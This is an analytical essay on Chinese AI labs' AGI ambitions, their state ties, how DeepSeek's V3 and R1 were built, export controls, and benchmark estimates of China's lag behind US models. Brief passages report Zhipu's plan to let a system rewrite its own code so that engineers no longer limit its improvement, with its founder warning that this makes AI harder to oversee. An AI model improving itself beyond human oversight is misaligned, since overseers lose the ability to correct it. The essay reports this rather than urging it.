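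By May 2026, DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng was speaking to investors in a four-hour online meeting. The Low Down's *Full Transcript of DeepSeek Founder Liang Wenfeng's Fundraising Meeting* comes from an unofficial recording that Liang has not confirmed. Bloomberg had not authenticated the viral posts about his remarks either, according to China Money Network's *DeepSeek Pauses Funding Round After Viral Comments on US-China AI Competition* (2026). But Liang's reaction to the leak suggests that much of the material is genuine. He was annoyed enough to put his next funding round on hold, according to *DeepSeek pauses fundraising after founder's leaked comments go viral* (Stanciuc, 2026).

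In the transcript, Liang says that a DeepSeek model should be useful to DeepSeek before it is useful to anyone else. Such a model helps its developers finish the next one sooner, which he calls the fastest route to AGI. So far the model works only alongside people. The main obstacle is continual learning, a model's ability to keep acquiring knowledge, and he admits that nobody has found a method that works. Robots come last in his plan, because AI that can do research could then design them. The Chinese scientists who see robots as the way to reach AGI favor the opposite order.

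Liang told investors that companies like his would never make windfall profits, an unlikely claim for a sales pitch. Jiang (2026) reports in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* that he also put in about 20 billion yuan (roughly $3 billion) of his own money, out of some 50 billion raised. That investment is hard to explain unless he believes in the company, and he kept telling investors that its purpose was AGI.

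### Alibaba, Zhipu and Tencent

At Alibaba's annual cloud conference on September 24, 2025, chief executive Wu Yongming (also known as Eddie Wu) said that AGI "now appears inevitable" and would lead to superintelligence once models could improve their own designs and training. Geopolitechs' *Alibaba CEO* has the full speech in English. Wu told the audience of developers that this future would need enormous computing power, that perhaps five or six "super AI clouds" worldwide could supply it, and that Alibaba was building one. Because Alibaba sells computing power, his forecast also implies demand for its product.

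He also used his terms loosely. Six weeks later, at a conference in Wuzhen, he described AGI as a stage that the industry was already entering (zhangxinyue, 2025, *The Next Generation of Computers is the Super AI Cloud*), although nothing had happened in the meantime to make AGI a fact rather than a prediction.

Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, set out a more specific plan in *The Great Wave Has Arrived*, a letter to staff dated July 11, 2026. He defined AGI as the sum of all human intelligence, able to produce original knowledge on the level of the theory of relativity, which most people would call superintelligence. He wrote that models were already writing code, preparing data and training themselves. Over the next two years, Zhipu would put research ahead of quick revenue. It also planned to let a system rewrite its own code inside a secure test environment, so that human engineers would no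 longer limit how fast it improved.

Tang addressed the letter to anyone who cares about the future of AI, as well as to his staff. The Chinese press published it the same day, and TechNode's *Zhipu AI founder outlines Touch High plan for AGI research* (2026) covered it in English two days later. Zhipu had just sold HK$31.4 billion (about $4 billion) of new shares and promised to spend the money by the end of 2027, according to 字母榜's *中国最像Anthropic的公司，要移走“三座大山”* (2026), so the letter also showed the buyers what their money would fund.

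Tang's claims in September were more modest and easier to check. He said that Zhipu got one of its models running on Chinese-made chips within two weeks, with agents powered by another Zhipu model, GLM-5.3, doing most of the work (Yicai, 2026). Zhipu automatically checked whether the agents succeeded, so each finished task could also help to train the next model. Tang said that full recursive self-improvement was still a long way off. *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI* (Li, 2026) reports that by November he was calling it a critical path to AGI and warning that it would make AI harder for people to oversee.

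Other labs are interested in the same idea. In March 2026, Luo Fuli, who leads model development at the phone maker Xiaomi, told policymakers and investors at a state-backed forum that "self-evolution" would be the biggest trend in AI over the next year (Chow, 2026, *China races against US for AI's holy grail*). Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, has called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea", according to jacquesthibs.

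### What the labs do

Most Chinese AI companies are not trying to build AGI. China has about 5,100 AI firms, according to a count Lin cites, and only a handful train frontier models. Liang and Tang both describe their industry this way. In 2024 Liang recalled that after ChatGPT came out, Chinese investors and large technology companies thought the gap with America was too wide and chose to work on applications. Tang wrote in 2026 that the industry was still rushing to make money. Both were presenting their own companies as exceptions, so they may overstate the contrast, but their accounts fit the official emphasis on applications.

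DeepSeek's behavior fits Liang's words best. It publishes its methods, and last year it considered shutting down its consumer products because they got so little attention, according to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*. Its researchers can spend half their time on projects they choose. But the work is often more mundane than the mission. In the transcript, Liang says half of his core researchers are labeling data and that the most important product for now is a coding agent.

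Zhipu's aims are harder to judge. It has concentrated on coding since early 2025, and by March 2026 its model services were earning revenue at an annual rate of 1.7 billion yuan, up sixtyfold in twelve months. Focusing on coding would have made sense whether Tang wanted AGI or customers. A better test of Zhipu's aims will come if self-training starts to compete with its commercial products for chips.

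Alibaba's spending shows even less about its beliefs, because it can rent its new data centers to banks and retailers if superintelligence never arrives.

Competition also limits what a sincere founder can do. Lin describes a price war in which ByteDance cut the price of its main model by 99 percent in May 2024, and DeepSeek permanently cut the price of its latest model by 75 percent two years later. Companies with such thin margins struggle to pay for research that may not produce anything for years. Liang expects only three or four serious Chinese competitors to remain.

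### AGI but not superintelligence?

Thompson (2026) recalls in *How China Thinks About AI* that several experts long insisted that China's government and labs were not "AGI-pilled". But by November 2026, jacquesthibs had the impression that Chinese companies were becoming "AGI-pilled but not ASI-pilled" (ASI is artificial superintelligence), meaning that they expect AI to match people but do not take seriously what might follow if it far surpassed them.

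This misdescribes what at least two of the companies say they are building. Wu called AGI a beginning and superintelligence the next step. Tang wrote that the road to superintelligence was already open, and he cited a Google DeepMind report on how it might arrive even if no single model ever surpassed a human. If the number of human-level systems grew tenfold a year, there could be 100 million within five years. They would all share what they learned and together would amount to a superintelligence.

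The impression is more accurate about the consequences of AGI. Wu describes a superintelligence that would design better cars and cure diseases, and his speech contains nothing about one country using it to dominate others. According to ChinaTalk, Liang never raised the dangers of AGI in his four hours with investors, and he did not sound as if he was racing against time. He expects progress to speed up as AI helps with research, but he does not expect a critical point at which everything changes. DeepSeek and Zhipu also still give away their models' weights.

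Tang is a partial exception. In a letter, he noted that the head of a foreign AI company had warned that AI would reshape the balance of power, and he wrote that Zhipu's work should help protect national security. He also wanted research on controlling superintelligence to keep pace with efforts to build it. Yet in the same letter he promised to keep releasing models for anyone to download.

If most Chinese founders do not expect the first superintelligence to determine who runs the world, they have less reason to take risks to build it first. But they could still build a superintelligence and gain a decisive advantage by accident.

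The term "super intelligence" has become a poor guide to what Chinese labs are building. Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026 to call AI "super intelligence", according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026), and Chinese founders may soon use the term more often simply because it is official.

### How DeepSeek came to have state investors

Officials took an interest in DeepSeek only after it had succeeded. In January 2025 they invited Liang to give his views on government policy at a symposium, where he sat among officials and heads of state-owned companies, according to Fidelity's *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation*. That month the state broadcaster CGTN (2025) ran an admiring profile that mentioned his AGI goal. Beijing evidently did not object to the goal, but the profile is weak evidence that it shared the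 goal, because broadcasters everywhere like to cover local successes.

Liang himself led DeepSeek's first outside funding round in 2026, though many people had expected the state's main chip fund to lead it. Tencent put in about 10 billion yuan and the battery maker CATL about 5 billion, and China's national AI investment fund also took part, according to China Money Network's *DeepSeek Nears $12 Billion Funding Round Supported by Tencent and CATL* (2026). In October DeepSeek raised nearly $16 billion more from investors that included some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions, according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*.

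In the transcript of the May meeting, Liang says that the government "won't give me a single cent". ChinaTalk doesn't take this literally and thinks he wanted to reassure investors that he would manage their money soundly. A state fund's investment also isn't a gift, since the fund hopes to profit when DeepSeek goes public. Still, the state is now a part owner of DeepSeek, which relied on Liang's hedge fund in early 2025.

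Huawei's chip allocation suggests a looser relationship between DeepSeek and the state. Huawei allocated DeepSeek 16,000 of its Ascend 950 chips, fewer than it sold to larger internet companies, according to ChinaTalk's reading of the leaked minutes. If Beijing had made AGI its top priority, it could have pressed Huawei to favor DeepSeek, which talks mostly about AGI. Liang reportedly said that he bought Huawei's chips mainly to support the Chinese chip industry, and that his rivals needed them more because DeepSeek could get some "noncompliant" chips.

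The state has been most forceful when people or companies try to leave. It has limited researchers' travel and ordered Meta to undo its purchase of Manus, which makes an AI agent for everyday office tasks, not a frontier model. Blocking a large foreign deal over an application company fits a general policy of keeping technology and talent at home better than a special concern with AGI. But a founder who built something much more valuable could hardly expect to take it abroad.

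### Whether a lab's goal counts as China's

Matthew Johnson's assumption that big companies express the state's priorities has some support. Chinese law lets the government compel companies to cooperate, and state funds now own part of DeepSeek. If China's leaders disliked what these companies were trying to build, they could stop them. Founders also use the state's language. Tang wrote that AI must serve "national strategy", and ChinaTalk pointed out phrases like "historic mission" in Liang's remarks to investors.

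But leaders tolerate many goals that they don't share. A Chinese founder would be unwise to say that his company did not serve the national strategy, so the phrase is weak evidence of who chose the goal. Liang chose to pursue AGI years before any official invited him to a meeting. The state also has more than one set of interests. According to Lin, more than thirty provincial governments back their own AI companies, often against one another. Anhui's plan gives competition with other regions as the reason. DeepSeek also neglects its consumer products and gives its models away, so it would be an odd choice for bringing about the widespread, state-controlled use of AI that VandeHei describes.

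An American planner could still reply that Liang's motives don't matter, because the Party would take control of his AGI soon after he built it, even if no one in the Politburo wants AGI today. The Manus order and the travel rules make this argument more plausible than it was in 2024.

To benefit from taking over DeepSeek, officials would have to recognize AGI in time and find something worth seizing. If DeepSeek had already published the weights, American labs would have them too, and Beijing would gain no exclusive advantage. A takeover could also drive away researchers who joined because they could choose their own work. The risk of losing them would matter less as AI took over more of the research, because the state would then need the computers and the weights more than the staff. State investors may also give Beijing earlier warning of a breakthrough than it would have had when High-Flyer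 owned the whole company.

Even if the Chinese government would probably take over a lab that got close to AGI, the lab would first have to get that close with its own resources. So the case for a US crash program based on fear of such a takeover depends mainly on how close a lab like DeepSeek can get, and much less on what the Politburo thinks of AGI now.

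## What the DeepSeek releases of early 2025 showed

DeepSeek's models were the first widely noticed sign in the US of how close a Chinese lab could get to leading American labs with its own money. V3, a general language model, came out in December 2024. R1, which works through problems step by step before answering, followed on January 20, 2025. Within weeks, different people were citing the models as a reason to build AGI faster, to tighten or loosen export controls, and to doubt that AI needed so much spending.

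### How DeepSeek built V3 and R1

V3 is a "mixture of experts" model. Much of its network consists of small sub-networks (the "experts"), and it uses only a few of them for each word or piece of a word. V3 therefore processes each word or piece with only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters, about 5.5 percent, which makes it much cheaper to train and run than a conventional model of the same size.

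The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes other savings. DeepSeek compressed the data that a model keeps in memory about earlier text, and did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones. Its engineers also had the chips exchange data while calculating. This was especially useful because the chips, Nvidia H800s, had slower connections than the H100s that American labs were buying.

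Few of these ideas were new. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) traces the mixture-of-experts design to a Google translation model from 2020. The achievement was making everything work together at this scale, which perhaps three to five other labs could do well, according to Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models*.

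R1's training method was more surprising. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a preliminary model, R1-Zero, that learned to reason by trial and error, without human examples of reasoning to copy. For each problem in mathematics, coding or logic, the model produced 16 answers. A program checked whether each was correct and followed the required format, and gave it a reward, *r*. DeepSeek then scored each answer against the others in its group:

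score = (*r* − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

If 4 of the 16 answers are right and earn 1, while the other 12 earn 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right answer then scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes answers like the right ones more likely. The usual method needs a second model, often about as large as the first, to estimate how good an answer is. Comparing answers within a group removes the need for that second model.

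During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics contest for American high-school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. The model began to write longer answers and check its own work, but its answers also mixed English with Chinese and were hard to read. DeepSeek began R1's training with a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, and later added about 800,000 samples that also covered subjects such as writing and factual questions.

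### The results against OpenAI's models

DeepSeek compared V3 with GPT-4o, OpenAI's general model from May 2024. It compared R1 with the December 2024 version of o1, OpenAI's reasoning model. The scores are percentages.

| Test | V3 | GPT-4o | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (contest mathematics) | 39.2 | 9.3 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 59.1 | 49.9 | 71.5 | 75.7 |
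| LiveCodeBench (contest programming) | 36.2 | 32.9 | 65.9 | 63.4 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 42.0 | 38.8 | 49.2 | 48.9 |
| Aider-Polyglot (editing code) | 49.6 | 16.0 | 53.3 | 61.7 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 24.9 | 38.2 | 30.1 | 47.0 |

R1 was about level with o1 on contest problems and software repair, somewhat behind on science and code editing, and far behind on factual knowledge. DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because it had trouble accessing the model from mainland China, so the two companies may have tested under different conditions. But R1 also did well on Chatbot Arena, a test DeepSeek did not run, where people vote between two answers without knowing which models wrote them. In the January 24 ranking, adjusted for writing style, R1 shared first place with o1 and a Google model.

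### What the $5.6 million covered

DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s to train V3, for a total of 2.788 million GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip working for one hour). That comes to about 1,361 hours per chip, or 57 days. DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour:

2,788,000 × $2 = $5,576,000

DeepSeek did not publish a cost figure for R1 until September 2025. Training R1-Zero took 101,000 GPU-hours (512 chips for about 198 hours), training R1 itself took another 41,000, and preparing data took 5,000. At the same price of $2 per GPU-hour, the total of 147,000 GPU-hours comes to $294,000. V3 and R1 together cost about $5.9 million by this method.

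These sums leave out most of the cost of running an AI lab. DeepSeek said the V3 figure excluded earlier research and trial runs. It also excludes salaries and the cost of buying chips. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, an essay from late January 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cited reports that DeepSeek had about 50,000 chips of the H800's generation, which he valued at about $1 billion. He could not confirm the reports. At that price per chip, the 2,048 chips used for V3 would have cost about $41 million, seven times the V3 figure.

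V3's $6 million cost should be compared with the cost of a single American training run. Amodei estimated that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which he considered better than V3, cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. *DeepSeek Ups the Open Weights Ante* reports that Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model took more than ten times as many GPU-hours as V3. V3 was therefore cheap, but other companies had not spent billions to do the same thing.

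Amodei argued that V3 was not unusually cheap for its date. He estimated that the cost of reaching a given level of ability was falling about fourfold a year, and he judged V3 to be about a factor of two behind the American models. Together, these imply that V3 should cost an eighth as much as a model from a year earlier. If Sonnet cost $40 million, the expected cost would be $5 million. But the factor of two is his own judgment, and V3 beat GPT-4o on most of the tests above. Without it, the expected cost would be $10 million, and DeepSeek was roughly twice as efficient as expected. That is impressive engineering, but far less than the upheaval in AI economics that many people thought they were seeing.

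### The reaction in January 2025

DeepSeek published V3's cost in December, a month before the stock market sell-off. By Monday, January 27, DeepSeek's iPhone app had overtaken ChatGPT, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. Nvidia's shares fell about 17 percent that day, and US stocks lost more than $1 trillion in value, according to Meyer's *Trump seemed blindsided by the sudden rise of Chinese AI service DeepSeek* (2025). Nvidia's shares had largely recovered by late February.

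President Trump called the release "a wake-up call for our industries". The investor Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment" and "a profound gift to the world". Unlike the Soviet Union, which did not publish Sputnik's design, DeepSeek let American labs download R1 and read how it was made. The labs also responded without waiting for the government. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to bring forward some releases, and Meta reportedly set up four "war rooms" of engineers to study DeepSeek's methods, according to Fortune's *Trump calls DeepSeek a ‘wake-up call’ for U.S. tech* (2025).

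The law firm Mintz (2025) reported calls in Washington from lawmakers and technology companies for stronger controls on chip exports and tariffs on imported chips. Axios (2025) asked two USCC commissioners whether DeepSeek made their proposed AGI project more urgent. Michael Kuiken said the country should assume that China could surprise it at any time and should act decisively to get the project going. Randall Schriver instead linked the release to export controls, saying the timing was "really quite helpful" for an administration considering tighter ones.

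In May Kuiken went further, saying he assumed that China's "best is behind the curtain" and that Americans should assume so "at all times", according to The Washington Times (2025). China may be hiding its best models, but someone who always assumes so has decided before seeing any particular model, and would have held the same view if R1 had been mediocre.

### "China has caught up"

R1 was the first model to publicly match o1, before any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or Meta, as Ball wrote in *What DeepSeek r1 Means* (2025). It came about four months after OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024, which showed that Chinese labs could follow within months rather than years.

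But R1 appeared when catching up was unusually easy. Amodei pointed out that training models to reason was so new that spending $1 million instead of $100,000 still brought huge gains, so several companies with a good base model could produce a reasoning model. He expected this to change quickly as labs began to spend hundreds of millions. DeepSeek later reported a figure of $294,000, which supports his account of how cheap this stage was. For V3, which used more mature methods, Amodei put DeepSeek's lag at seven to ten months.

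His prediction has held up fairly well, since American companies set every new high score on Epoch AI's index from August 2025 to June 2026. DeepSeek had caught up with them in one new kind of training, but not across the frontier.

Even if China had caught up, a faster American program would not necessarily be the right response. OpenAI hid o1's methods and most of its reasoning, yet DeepSeek produced a rival within months. (OpenAI suspected that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models, which DeepSeek denied.) If new ideas give a lab a lead of only a few months, a government project that just found them sooner would gain no more than that. To keep its lead, it would need something that a clever team cannot reproduce, such as far more chips.

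### Whether export controls had failed

Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the controls might be speeding up Chinese progress by forcing engineers who were short of chips to use them efficiently. DeepSeek's work on moving data between chips partly supports this, since it addressed a weakness that Nvidia had built into the H800 to satisfy the 2022 rules. But American labs also want efficiency, because every saving lets them train a better model for the same money. And if the reports of 50,000 chips were right, DeepSeek was less short of chips than it seemed. Amodei guessed that the major American labs had only two to three times as many.

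The timing of the chip sales also weakened the claim that the controls had failed. The H800 was legal to sell to China until October 2023, and Nvidia confirmed that it had delivered R1's chips before the ban, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000*. Heim and Huang argued in ChinaTalk that real restrictions had begun only with that ban, so it was too early to call them ineffective.

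RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), a commentary first published in The Wire China, blamed the Commerce Department, which recognized the mistake in its 2022 rules within a month but took a year to correct it. The weaker H20, which was still legal in early 2025, would have given DeepSeek 6.7 times less computing performance per chip. If training had slowed in proportion, V3 would have taken more than a year to train instead of 57 days.

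Supporters of the controls had evidence too, though they also overstated it. Liang Wenfeng had said in his July 2024 interview that his company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not money. That suggests the controls hurt, although a founder who wants them lifted has a reason to say so. Amodei concluded from DeepSeek's mixture of banned, formerly legal and still legal chips that the controls were "actually working and adapting". The mixture fits slow and leaky controls at least as well, especially since he thought it very likely that smugglers had supplied some of the chips. His better argument was that a country can hide the purchase of $1 billion worth of chips, but hardly $100 billion, and he expected AI smarter than almost all humans to require millions of chips.

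Later events fit the argument about scale better than either verdict of January 2025. The controls clearly did not stop Chinese labs, which went on releasing strong models, many of them trained on Nvidia chips in other countries. But in 2026 the commission still found a substantial gap in compute and attributed it largely to the controls. At DeepSeek's investor meeting that May, someone asked Liang how long China's shortage of compute would hold back AGI, a question that would have made little sense if clever engineering had removed the need for chips.

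### Whether cheap training made a giant project pointless

The $294,000 training cost given for DeepSeek's R1 covered only the final stages of one model. It did not include the $5.6 million for V3 or everything DeepSeek had spent on learning how to build the models. In September 2025, ITPro's *DeepSeek’s R1 model training costs pour cold water* compared the $294,000 with Amodei's projection that training a single model might one day cost $100 billion, and wrongly said the new figure had "completely shot down" his claims.

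The inference is also mistaken because the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability is different from the cost of staying in front. If a new technique halves the price of a given result, a lab with $100 million will usually still spend it all and get something better. CSET found soon after the crash that the major developers had not scaled back their plans for more compute. By 2026 American spending plans were far larger, and DeepSeek itself was raising billions of dollars.

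A better argument against a giant state project is that reproducing a breakthrough costs much less than making one. Washington could spend $100 billion on an advance that a rival reproduces a few months later for a fraction of the price. The project would still make sense if those months were enough to secure a decisive advantage, or if the rival lacked the chips to exploit the advance. Private investment had also begun to make a state project look redundant. Days before the crash, Stargate's backers had announced their $500 billion venture, which some analysts were already calling the "Manhattan Project" of AI, according to The Diplomat (2025).

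### How much the releases should have changed people's minds

Before R1, the accepted view in Washington was that Chinese AI was two years behind, according to the newsletter From the New World. Someone who believed this should have cut the estimate by more than half, given a lag of seven to ten months for V3, by Amodei's estimate, and four months for R1. Someone who already thought the lag was about fifteen months, as the commission's most favorable evidence for China implied, should have cut it by less, perhaps a third to a half. Both had good reason to think more highly of Chinese engineers, but little reason to change their estimate of how many advanced chips China could make or buy in 2027, because V3 and R1 ran on chips that Nvidia had already delivered.

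Observers could learn much less from the releases about what Beijing wanted. A hedge fund had paid for DeepSeek, and the company gave its best model away, which a government running a secret crash program would probably have prevented. Suppose, for illustration, that an observer gave a 20 percent chance that such a program existed and thought an open release of this kind half as likely if it did as if it did not. R1 should then have lowered the estimate to about 11 percent. It is hard to choose reasonable numbers that make R1 strong evidence for a crash program. Yet in June 2025 Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi told a House hearing that China was making "an all-out push to dominate AGI" (U.S. Congress, 2025). DeepSeek's success made such a push more feasible but did not show that it had begun.

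### What China did with DeepSeek

The Chinese government embraced DeepSeek's success but focused mostly on products. Liang's January meeting with Premier Li Qiang reportedly concerned the government's annual work report. The finished report called for "the extensive application of large AI models" and for phones and computers with AI built in, and repeated the previous year's "AI+" initiative. ChinaTalk's Skeptic said that if Liang had hoped to interest Li in a push for AGI, he seems to have failed. Officials also used meetings with Liang and other founders to signal that the earlier crackdown on technology companies was over.

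Companies hurried to add DeepSeek's models to everything from WeChat to air conditioners. The open weights made this easy.

There were also some signs of greater ambition. In February Gao Wen, a scientist who had once briefed Xi on AI, wrote in the *People's Daily* that the world was moving from weak AI to strong AI, and called the technology a commanding height in the competition between great powers. The venture capitalist Allen Zhu had dismissed believers in AGI as "delusional" a year earlier, but now said DeepSeek was almost making him believe in it. Alibaba announced it would spend more on computing infrastructure in three years than it had in the previous ten. But the Chinese government did not put DeepSeek in charge of a national effort.

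## How far Chinese models trail American ones

R1 came out about four months after OpenAI previewed the model it matched. Later estimates of China's lag range from a few weeks to eight months, partly because people measure it differently.

### Counting the months

The usual way to measure the gap is to count the time between an American model first reaching a score and a Chinese model matching it. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the AI researcher Raschka (2026) did this on December 3 with an index that the testing company Artificial Analysis designed for comparing models over time. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model on that index, scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, on September 1.

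The measured lag also depends on the end date. Moonshot opened K3.1 Pro to paying customers on October 23, 52 days after September 1, and published the weights on November 4, after 64 days. By December 3 the lag had grown to 93 days because Moonshot had released nothing better. A lag measured this way grows daily until the follower releases a stronger model, so articles written in the week of a big Chinese release describe the gap at its narrowest.

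American scores also rise in jumps, so the estimated lag depends on whether one picks the American model just above the Chinese score or the one just below it, as the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* Raschka's method picks the one above, which tends to make the lag look shorter. Claude Fable 5 had reached at least 323 on June 9, and no closed model reached 337 until September. Had American scores risen smoothly, they would probably have passed 337 that summer, which would put K3.1 Pro between 93 and 177 days behind on December 3.

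Measurement error also makes the gap uncertain. On Epoch AI's index, a reasoning model that Alibaba released in July 2025 scored 145.3, a level OpenAI's o3 had passed 100 days earlier. But the plausible range for Alibaba's score was about 142 to 148. The best score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so an error of three points in either direction equals almost three months of progress.

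### The estimates since early 2025

In January 2026 Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. It has also estimated how far open-weight models from any country trail closed ones. The average lag was three months in its October 2025 estimate and four months for January to May 2026. The four-month lag corresponds to a gap of eight index points. At a rate of 14 points a year, that gap would be almost seven months, so Epoch's data can support quite different estimates of the same lag.

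The US government's estimates come from the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI (2026) treats models as students and test tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and scored its ability at 800, compared with 1,260 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On CAISI's scale, 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten, so a gap of 460 points multiplies them by about 14. GPT-5.5 should therefore solve about 93 percent of the tasks that V4 has an even chance of solving. V4 scored closest to GPT-5, which was eight months old at the time of the test.

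CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that Zhipu's June 2026 model was about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of six months.

In July, Moonshot's Kimi K3 led some analysts to argue that China was closing the gap. Artificial Analysis ranked it behind only Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute argued in a report called "China has caught up in frontier AI" that K3 had overturned the conventional estimate of a six-to-eight-month gap. Shen (2026), in *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*, cited analysts who thought the gap could shrink to weeks. Zvi Mowshowitz was much less impressed in his review, *On Kimi K3*, where he put the model at least four months behind and guessed six.

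| Source | Models | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | DeepSeek R1, January 2025 | 130 days |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Best open-weight models | 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI, January 2026 | Chinese models since 2023 | 7 months on average |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight models | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
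| Mowshowitz, July 2026 | Kimi K3 | At least 4 months, probably 6 |
| Raschka | Kimi K3, when its weights came out | 95 days |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, November 2026 | 64 days |

Raschka's figures suggest that the best Chinese labs have moved somewhat closer to American ones since R1, but *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that the gap was smallest around R1. Neither source supports the claim that Chinese models have caught up or shows the lag shrinking steadily toward zero.

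A month of lag may also mean a larger gap in capability than it used to. On Epoch AI's index, models without step-by-step reasoning improved by six points a year, while the frontier has improved by 14 points a year since reasoning models arrived. A seven-month lag amounts to 3.5 points at the slower pace and about eight at the faster one. Mowshowitz made the same point about K3, which he said was fewer months behind than earlier Chinese models, "but the months are denser now".

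### Why one model can look level and far behind

K3.1 Pro's ranking fell sharply within a week, although the model had not changed. On its launch day, Artificial Analysis scored it at 55, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Four days later, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced several of the tests in its main index, so that for the first time most of the weight went to tests with private questions or answers. Claude Opus 5.5 still scored 58, but K3.1 Pro fell to 46.

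In early December, K3.1 Pro ranked twelfth with a score of 47, against 65 for Claude Fable 5.2, according to an essay by the Chinese AI entrepreneur Qi Ruifeng (2026), *美国大模型为何再度领先？*. Qi thinks the United States has pulled ahead again. Scores from different versions of the index cannot be compared directly, so the drop from 55 to 46 does not support this view. Better evidence is that the gap has grown from 12 points to 18 since the version changed. That growth does not depend on one model, since GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon both scored 62. But Chinese labs have had only a few weeks to respond to these releases.

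Alibaba's Qwen4-Max is harder to rank. Alibaba launched it in mid-November and claimed that it rivaled Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, according to Bloomberg, but did not publish the weights. Raschka's comparison, which covers only open-weight models, therefore excludes it. K3.1 Pro was still the highest-ranked Chinese model on Qi's list in December, so Alibaba's claim should count as weak evidence until outsiders have tested Qwen4-Max.

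Developers can train on material that resembles well-known tests, or simply publish the results that flatter them. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, V4 was level with American models about two months old. CAISI, which had committed to its own set of tests in advance, found a lag of eight months. Its scores for three models, in percent, show where the difference lies:

| Test | GPT-5.5 | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
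|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (contest mathematics) | 100 | 99 | 97 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 96 | 91 | 90 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 81 | 75 | 74 |
| CTF-Archive (hacking challenges) | 71 | 39 | 32 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 78 | 42 | 44 |

On the first two tests all three models score near the maximum, so the scores can hardly show a difference in ability. The same problem affects gaps stated in percent, such as the 2.7 percent gap in Stanford's 2026 AI Index, which Caixin Global (2026) reported as near parity. PortBench is CAISI's own test and its questions are private, which makes it the best evidence in the table that familiar tests overstate Chinese models' ability. But CTF-Archive is public, so private questions cannot fully explain the gap. Neither Chinese developer had featured CTF-Archive in its own results,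 and they may have worked less on hacking.

*How far behind are open models?* found the same pattern, with a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. One exception is FrontierCode 2.0, a private test that grades a model's code by whether a project's maintainers would accept it. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 28 percent and K3.1 Pro 25.5 percent, against 25.7 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon (杨, 2026, *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*). The leading Chinese labs are about level with Google on this kind of work, but behind the best American model.

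Long tasks tend to show larger gaps than short questions. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers a test in which models had to break into a simulated company network in 32 steps. K3 got through 17 on average, GLM-5.2 through 11 and the leading American models through 28.5, according to The Decoder. K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, so it had the ability but was unreliable, which would matter to an employer or an army.

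Still, Chinese models' practical abilities have improved a great deal. SemiAnalysis argues that benchmarks lose their value as models master them. In December 2024, DeepSeek V3 almost matched GPT-4o on the benchmarks of GPT-4o's era, scoring 94.1 to GPT-4o's 95.5, but by then OpenAI had moved on to reasoning models. SemiAnalysis found that DeepSeek's R1 did little valuable work despite its scores, whereas Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 can do real programming jobs. Chinese models can therefore become far more useful and dangerous from one year to the next, even if they stay the same number of months behind.

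K3.1 Pro also needs a lot of computation to reach its scores. According to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, it produced 150 million tokens (words or pieces of words) on the older index, while the median for similar models was 87 million. A lab short of chips could match an American model on a test but be unable to run many copies of its own model.

### What neither side has released

All these estimates compare models that outsiders can use or test. Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. For example, OpenAI announced o3 on December 20, 2024, but did not release it until April 16, 2025. Measuring a Chinese lab's lag from the release date understates it by almost four months.

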